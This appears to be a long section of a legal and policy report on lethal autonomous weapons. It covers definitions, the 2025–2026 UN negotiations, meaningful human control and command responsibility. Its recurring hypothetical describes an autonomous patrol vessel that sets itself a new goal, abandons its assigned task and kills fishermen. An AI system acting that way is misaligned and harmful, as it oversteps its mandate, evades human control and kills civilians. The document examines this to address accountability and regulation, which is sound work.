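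China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. They are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they evolve. Evolving here means learning from the environment and expanding their capabilities beyond what people expect. The paper presents the five characteristics as a set, so a weapon with a working off switch would not qualify. Evolution in this sense differs from goal formation, because a language-model planner can adopt a new goal without learning anything, and a missile could learn to recognise ships better while keeping the same goal.

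The table applies these definitions, and the one that UN negotiators had drafted by December 2025, to real systems.

| System | UN draft | Britain, until 2022 | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, which hunts radars | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Arguably | No | No | No, since its crew can stop it |
| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Naval Research Laboratory's survey vehicle | No, unarmed | No, since it follows rules | No, unarmed | No, unarmed |
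| Software that turns a commander's intent into tasks | Only if joined to weapons it can fire | Arguably | Only if it is part of a weapon and can change the mission | Only if it is part of a weapon with all five features |

A government that adopts one of the three national definitions can condemn autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own weapons. This was a fair criticism of the old British definition when no machine could interpret intent, but it is less fair now that the Pentagon has run a prize challenge for orchestrator software meant to do so. The old British definition describes that software better than the UN draft does.

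### What the negotiators wrote about missions

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement.

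The *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This would cover the planning agent and the missile with automatic approval, a case that Directive 3000.09 leaves uncertain.

The text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control". To achieve this, it said, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or equip it to disable itself.

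Under another measure, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. The measure comes very close to regulating goal formation. Unlike the US directive's rule on modified weapons, it covers changes the weapon makes by itself, such as the patrol vessel's decision to go after the launch site.

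The clause has three weaknesses. "Significantly" is open to interpretation, so the vessel's developer could describe an hour spent following a fishing boat as a minor adjustment. "Human intervention" might mean approval, or only the chance to object. The clause also applies only to lethal autonomous weapons as the text defines them. If a watch officer selects every target, the vessel falls outside that definition, and the clause does not restrict changes the vessel makes to its own mission.

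### What the September report lost

The chair's team was already revising the text by 28 January 2026, when *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reported on a consultation with observers. By August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was willing to accept the latest draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions, according to its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

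One addition would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out a civilian bus carrying troops, which is a military objective only while it carries them and may be full of civilians by the time a weapon arrives.

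The restriction to military objectives by nature would be especially useful for machines that form goals. Whether a fishing boat is a military objective depends on how someone is using it or intends to use it, and a vessel that has set itself the goal of ending all attacks from a coast may classify many boats as suspicious. A warship is a military objective regardless of what the vessel infers about it. The drawback is that the vessel could not target attackers in fishing boats unless a person selected them, and in a strait like this one, those could be most of the attackers.

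The group got neither addition. It adopted its report on 4 September, after US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it, according to a Washington Post account summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the same adoption date. The Post reported that the two delegations removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement could have given the watch officer some protection against a planning agent that nominates 40 boats in a minute.

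The report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report also dropped ethical considerations and the references to design and development. The Red Cross had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

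These cuts make both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions harder to meet. It is hard to verify that a machine responds to the right reasons if nobody has to be able to explain its choices. Traceability in the technical sense means having a record of how a system reached a decision. This differs from the philosophers' tracing, but investigators would need such records to find the person who understood the system. Neither IANS nor Human Rights Watch lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions, though that does not prove it survived intact.

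### Where governments stand

In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026) that the US position had hardened during 2026. Washington wants something closer to guidelines than to a treaty because it considers the existing law of war adequate. Russia, India and Turkey support that view.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Under this approach, a state could hold that writing a vessel's mission order is enough control, and no other state would have grounds to object.

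China's statement at the same meeting was shorter and harder to interpret. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Together with its 2018 criteria, this position would let China support a treaty against weapons that no one can stop while still building nearly any weapon it might want.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by that meeting. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous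 weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

### The November conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for a week in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by the advocacy group Lex International. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed text.

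The treaty's supporters steadily made concessions. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to all of those terms, and they were gone by half past three.

States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and JURIST reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear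 mandate to negotiate.

The pessimists are more convincing on timing, since António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. The result is less clearly a loss on goal formation, because the new mandate settles so little of the content that a state could still propose a stronger clause on mission changes. That clause could also cover armed machines whose targets a person selects. The United States and Russia, which have just spent a year removing provisions, would have to consent to it.

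The UN General Assembly offers another route, because no state has a veto there. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to two days of consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one. In June, the ICRC (2026) called for the Assembly to reaffirm the urgency of negotiations.

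Such resolutions are not binding, but a majority can use the Assembly to start treaty talks, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. If the United States and Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still stigmatize the weapons, as the 1997 ban did with anti-personnel mines, but it would not govern how those two countries' vessels choose tasks.

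### Whether the phrase is too vague to apply

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control is too vague to serve as a rule. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that it was popular partly because nobody had agreed on its content. In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against a standard so demanding that weapons in use for decades would fail it. If control means watching each target until impact, many homing missiles and most artillery are unacceptable.

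Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that the law of war already relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which lawyers and commanders learn to apply. They can also point to more specific proposals. The Red Cross recommends limits on targets, duration, geographic scope, scale and situations of use, along with requirements for human-machine interaction (RCRC Conference, 2022). The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study for a member of the German parliament, sets out criteria that include understanding the system, predictability, monitoring and the ability to intervene effectively. It treats lost communication links and swarms as special cases.

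Such limits replace a vague question with specific ones that an officer or a court can answer. It may be hard to judge whether a commander had meaningful control over the patrol vessel, but anyone with the log can check whether it fired outside its area or after its two hours were up.

For a machine that forms goals, limits on target, time and place are not enough. Suppose the vessel may fire by itself on uncrewed explosive boats for two hours, within two nautical miles of the convoy. While it escorts the merchant ships, three fishing boats an hour pass within range of its weapons. If it mistakes one fishing boat in 1,000 for an explosive boat, the chance of at least one such mistake in two hours is about 0.6%. It then decides to find out where the explosive boats come from and moves to fishing grounds at the edge of its permitted area, where it meets 40 fishing boats an hour. Over two hours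 there, the chance rises to about 7.7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change of task can make a mistake about 13 times as likely, even when the limits on target, time and place stay the same.

A limit on tasks would close that gap. The commander could allow the vessel to leave its station only to identify a boat approaching the convoy, and require approval for anything else. In practice, the negotiators' clause on mission parameters would need to require this kind of limit, which is no vaguer than a limit on area.

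Part of the objection still holds, because limits make it possible to check whether a weapon has stayed within its bounds but don't determine how tight those bounds should be. An area of 200 miles and a period of a month are definite limits, but they would leave the commander with almost no control. The December text addressed this by stating that the people responsible must be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A commander could apply that test to tasks by asking, before launch, what the vessel might decide to do in the second hour. If neither the commander nor the engineers can give a reasonably complete answer, either the list of tasks or the mission is too long.

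## Command responsibility for goals no human set

Suppose a commander asks the engineers what a patrol vessel might decide to do in its second hour, gets a reasonable answer and launches it. The vessel then adopts a goal that nobody predicted, and fishermen die. A machine can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor can't easily treat the vessel as a subordinate whose crime the commander should have prevented. The prosecutor could instead treat the vessel as a weapon and the commander as the attacker, but the case would then depend on what the commander knew. Nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting when Bo (2025) examined the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. The answers therefore come from treaties, cases about human subordinates and scholars' arguments.

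### A superior's liability for subordinates

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It first entered treaty law in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977) holds superiors responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains that Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report grave breaches, the most serious violations.

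Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The ICRC points out in a note on the doctrine that this is not strict liability. A court cannot presume knowledge, though a superior who fails to stay informed can still be liable. The United States has not ratified the statute, but the ICRC considers the basic rule part of customary law, which binds all states.

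| Element | A lieutenant | The patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Superior and subordinate | Two people in a chain of command | A person and a piece of equipment |
| Effective control | The commander can order, discipline and remove the lieutenant | The commander can direct, limit and withdraw the vessel, but can't discipline it |
| Crime by the subordinate | Possible | Impossible, since the vessel has no guilty state of mind |
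| Knowledge | The commander knew or should have known of the crime | The commander can know of a danger, but not of a crime by the vessel |
| Failure to prevent or punish | The commander could have done either | The commander could only have prevented the harm |

Some scholars think command responsibility can cover machines. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in 2020 that control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because a commander can replace it, withdraw it or confine it to an area. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that this is true of every weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody considers a subordinate.

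Buchan and Tsagourias also note that a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. They conclude that the harmful act is enough, even if the machine has no criminal intent. But this reasoning relies on an exception made for people, and a machine can never form criminal intent. Its commander also couldn't fulfil the duties to punish it or refer it to prosecutors. Spadaro's reading fits the current law better, especially since the Rome Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

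The doctrine still applies to the people around the vessel. If the watch officer sees it closing on a fishing boat, could stop it and deliberately lets it fire, the officer may have committed a crime, and the commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish that crime. Spadaro also concludes from the case law that commanders should make sure operators know how the system can fail and how to switch it off, limit where and when they use it, and get reports on its attacks. For a machine that forms its own goals, reports on attacks alone would come too late, because commanders would not learn about the week in which the vessel kept choosing tasks that nearly led to an attack.

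### Liability for the attack itself

A person who orders or launches an attack with a machine can be directly liable for it. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the machine did anything criminal, only that the person committed the prohibited act with the required state of mind.

| The commander's state of mind | Enough for the ICC? | Enough for a grave breach under Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
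| Intent: wants the vessel to sink fishing boats | Yes | Yes |
| Practical certainty: knows it will, without wanting it | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness: sees the risk and accepts it | Probably not | Yes |
| Negligence: should have seen the risk but didn't | No | No |

The treaties differ over recklessness. Protocol I punishes attacks on civilians made "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary, quoted in Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts*, interprets that word to cover a person who accepts that a result may happen without being certain it will. Ordinary negligence is not enough, though it can lead to disciplinary punishment. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the ICC declined to lower that threshold in the Katanga case. Scholars still disagree about whether knowingly accepting a risk can ever be enough.

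*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) identifies two further problems with prosecuting people who supervise a weapon instead of firing it. First, the Rome Statute and Protocol I describe the crimes as acts, such as "launching" an attack. Protocol I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act, if the person had a duty to act, but it is uncertain whether the Rome Statute covers a failure to stop an attack. Second, neither treaty has a separate crime for an attack that simply fails to distinguish civilians from military targets. Judges have treated such attacks as attacks directed against civilians, but that crime implies an intention to hit them, which a careless supervisor lacks.

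A person can't be guilty of failing to do the impossible. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that in at least some cases liability depends on the user's ability to supervise, intervene and stop the attack, and she wants a treaty to guarantee that ability. Without that guarantee, jamming the link between an autonomous vessel and its watch officer would also remove the officer's liability.

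Under the Rome Statute, replacing a lieutenant with a machine probably reduces the commander's legal risk. Negligence is enough to convict a commander for failing to supervise people, but not for launching an attack. A commander who should have known that a lieutenant was about to sink a fishing boat can therefore go to prison for the lieutenant's crime, but probably can't if an autonomous vessel was about to sink it instead.

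The law leaves a larger gap when a machine chooses a bad goal than when it misidentifies a target. If the vessel mistakes a fishing boat for an explosive one, its error resembles a lieutenant's honest mistake, which is not a crime either. But if the vessel correctly identifies the fishing boat, it may still sink it because an empty sea makes the convoy safer. A lieutenant who knowingly did that would be a war criminal, and the commander could be liable for failing to prevent the crime.

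### What a commander has to foresee

A commander can be guilty without foreseeing each subgoal. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough to know that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If a commander knows that the vessel will kill fishermen, it is no defence that nobody could predict which goal would lead to the killings. But expecting the vessel to choose strange tasks does not make a commander guilty of a killing that nothing in those tasks suggested.

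*Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) distinguishes predictability, which is whether people can foresee what a system will do, from explainability, which is whether they can say why it does it. Learning reduces both, because some behaviour emerges only when the system interacts with its surroundings, and even its programmers can't predict that behaviour precisely. Greipl warns that this could make it hard to prove the required state of mind, even for people who use such systems to commit crimes on purpose. Predictability probably matters more in court, because a commander who had seen the same attack in 100 rehearsals would know what to expect even if no engineer could explain it.

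Unpredictability can also be an advantage, as in Greipl's example of the program that beat champions at the board game Go with moves that experts called "alien". A navy that wants a vessel to find responses nobody has thought of can't claim that it didn't expect surprises. But expecting surprises in general is far from knowing that civilians will die. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), Bo concludes that in most cases where people and machines work together, even a standard based on accepting a risk would not make the human responsible, because working with the machine changes what the person can notice.

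Causation raises a similar problem. Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) argues that both causation and the mental element are hard to determine when autonomous processes come between people's actions and the harm, because people can foresee less. Suppose the vessel leaves the convoy to inspect a harbour, a coastguard crew fires on it, and it fires back. The commander's order started this chain of events, but the vessel and the crew each made a choice after it.

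Before launch, the commander should ask which goals could take the vessel close to civilians, and what would stop it from firing there. Spadaro believes the duty to take constant care to spare civilians implicitly requires commanders to understand their weapons. Failing to ask may breach the duty to take precautions, but that breach isn't itself an international crime.

### Why the colonel's excuse does not carry over

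Under mission command, a colonel is not criminally liable for every subgoal a lieutenant adopts. The lieutenant chose the subgoal, has his own legal duties and can go to prison for breaking them. Responsibility spreads down the chain of command because a person at each level can bear it. The robot ethicist Peter Asaro, whom Spadaro quotes, argues that a commander can pass authority to use force only to another responsible human, and then has a duty to oversee that person.

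The colonel can also rely on what the lieutenant already knows. Crootof has pointed out that military training presupposes common sense and a basic morality. A colonel who orders a lieutenant to keep a road clear doesn't have to forbid him to shoot the villagers who use it. With an autonomous vessel, someone has to build in such limits or test whether the software will infer them.

Part of the excuse carries over, because a commander who had no idea that civilians were in danger lacks the guilty state of mind in both cases. But the vessel's commander can't say that another responsible person made the decision. The commander has to rely on test results and technical limits, and the more freely the vessel can form goals, the less those tests cover.

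In the drone swarm example, the target tank formation had scattered before the swarm arrived. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held liable under command responsibility if the swarm then broke the law of war. On Spadaro's reading, the commander could not, unless a human subordinate had committed a crime. Direct liability would depend on whether the commander expected the swarm to hunt for individual tanks and knew who else was in the area.

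### The responsibility gap and three ways to fill it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. People are usually responsible for a machine because they control how it behaves. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns in use, neither its maker nor its operator may have enough control to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007 and considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Programmers can't control choices the machine makes on its own, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so using such weapons would be wrong.

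Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, replies that wars already include deaths for which nobody is guilty. A reliable missile may malfunction, or a soldier may honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. He thinks the gap is worrying only if machines make it larger. Bo (2025) objects that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare machines with. She also argues that armies too readily describe failures of the whole targeting process as unavoidable mistakes. Her point about statistics is strong, but the lack of data also makes it hard to show that machines would increase the number of deaths for which nobody answers.

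The most common proposal for filling the responsibility gap is to hold the commander responsible for deciding to deploy the machine. This works when the danger was evident at launch, as with a weapon that often misidentifies boats. It works less well when the machine abandons the task for which the commander assessed the risk. Some writers would accept negligence as grounds for conviction, but Spadaro objects that this would punish people without sufficient fault, and Crootof thinks it unjust to convict commanders for actions they could "neither predict nor punish". Commanders could also be blamed for events they had little control over. Bo points out that studies of some air accidents found that pilots were blamed even though automated systems had taken over much of the control of the aircraft.

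Another proposal is to share responsibility among designers, testers and commanders. This fits the way control of such systems is spread across many people. However, criminal law doesn't normally add together what different people knew. An engineer may know that certain settings send the vessel towards fishing grounds, and the commander may know that the fishing fleet is out, but neither knows that an attack is coming. A case against the engineer would also have to link those settings to an armed conflict that may have started years later. Shared responsibility is easier to apply as a set of duties, with one named person signing for the list of permitted goals and another for the tests.

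Crootof's 2016 "war torts" proposal would make states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. In 2022 she extended it to civilian harm from lawful acts, whatever the means used. Victims wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew or why the machine chose its goal, so this proposal handles delegated goals best. It is harder to apply when the harm doesn't come directly from the machine's weapons. If the vessel frightens a coastguard crew into firing and they hit a tanker, the vessel's government will argue that someone else caused the damage. A rich state could also treat the payments as a running cost.

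No treaty has created such a scheme, but some writers have looked at how the law handles older weapons. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that obscured command responsibility threatens victims' right to a remedy, and uses landmines as a guide. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines calls on states that can help survivors to do so, without first finding out who laid the mine. A similar rule could help the fishermen's families, though it would do little to change how navies choose and limit their vessels' goals.

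### What states owe, and where US policy places the duty

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if they disobey orders. Article 91 of Protocol I requires compensation for violations where the case demands it. People in the armed forces deploy the vessel, so the state is responsible for its attacks even if software chose the goal. A state can also be responsible for failing to take precautions, even if no individual committed a crime.

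If the people who approved the strike on the school in Minab honestly believed, because of an outdated record, that the building was still a military site, they may have lacked the intent required for a war crime. The state might still be responsible if it failed to take feasible steps to check the record. Victims often depend on their own government to pursue a claim against the state responsible, because foreign states are usually immune from suit.

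The 2015 edition of the US Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted by Spadaro, says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons. A commander therefore can't defend an attack by arguing that the vessel assessed proportionality for itself. The question is whether the people who used it met their own duties. But this doesn't settle who must reassess proportionality when the vessel changes its task mid-mission. If the commander weighed the likely harm of escorting a convoy and the vessel switches to patrolling a fishing ground, nobody has weighed the harm of the new task. One remedy would be to lock the weapon whenever the vessel changes task, until a person has made that assessment.

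Under the heading "Accountability", NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, meaning its rules on speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), links accountability to the same subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command. A commander whose vessel kills foreign fishermen may be accountable under other rules, but the memorandum's accountability clause doesn't cover that case.

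The memorandum also requires national-security AI to comply with applicable law, and the White House wants the revised Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as a "succession of individuals", so a planning program can't be part of it. On this reading, an orchestrator may pass tasks to vessels, but the authority behind each task has to come from a person. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, so the fishermen's families couldn't use it in court.

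### One vessel, three commanders

Three versions of a hypothetical attack differ only in what the commander knew. In each, the commander unlocks the vessel's weapon for two hours, with orders to fire only on uncrewed explosive boats, some of which have been hiding among a fishing fleet. The enemy jams the link to the vessel. The vessel then adopts the goal of leaving no boats for attackers to hide among, and sinks a boat it has correctly identified as a fishing boat, killing three fishermen.

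In all three versions, the manufacturer had run 1,000 simulated missions. The vessel attacked fishing boats in 50 of them, the only 50 in which explosive boats had hidden among a fishing fleet. In the first version, the commander saw only the results of 300 sea trials, none of which ended in such an attack. In the second, the commander read that the vessel attacked fishing boats in 5% of simulated missions, but not under what circumstances. In the third, the commander read the full results and knew that explosive boats were hiding among the fleet that morning. The table assumes that both treaties apply.

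| | Clean sea trials | The 5% figure | The full results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty at the ICC of attacking civilians** | No | Probably not | Probably |
| **Guilty of a grave breach under Protocol I** | No | Arguably | Probably |
| **Liable for the vessel as a superior** | No | No | No |
| **State responsible** | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The commander who saw only the sea trials had no reason to expect this attack. Three hundred trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1%, but only in similar conditions. If the route ran past a known fishing ground, the commander should perhaps have asked why no trial had included a fishing fleet. Failing to ask would be negligence, which is not enough for a war crime, though a US commander could face a court-martial for dereliction of duty. Investigators should also ask who had the manufacturer's results and why the commander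 never received them.

A commander who launches despite the 5% figure knows that fishermen may die, but not that they will. The ICC would probably acquit. A court applying Protocol I might convict, depending on whether the commander accepted the risk and could have avoided it. Keeping the weapon locked until a watch officer approved each shot would have prevented the attack but would also have left the convoy without the vessel's fire while the link was jammed. A court would have to judge whether that justified leaving the weapon unlocked.

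The full results give the commander strong evidence of what will happen. Fifty attacks in 50 simulations imply an attack rate of at least 94%, at 95% confidence, in similar conditions. It wouldn't matter that the commander regretted the deaths in advance or couldn't explain why the vessel formed that goal. The best defence would be that simulated fishermen are a poor guide to real ones and that the commander honestly doubted the results.

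A commander who never opens the full results is legally safer than one who reads them. For human subordinates, the "should have known" rule removes much of this advantage. For machines, a force could order commanders to read and sign the results for each condition before unlocking a weapon. Disobeying that order would be a disciplinary offence even if not knowing the results prevented a conviction for a war crime.

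The first commander's position also changes once the vessel returns. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior may then have to keep the system out of service until engineers correct it. Sending the same vessel past the same fleet the next morning would be much harder to excuse. But if the log records only that the vessel fired on a fishing boat, the commander may blame the camera, order a better one and send the vessel out again with the same tendency.
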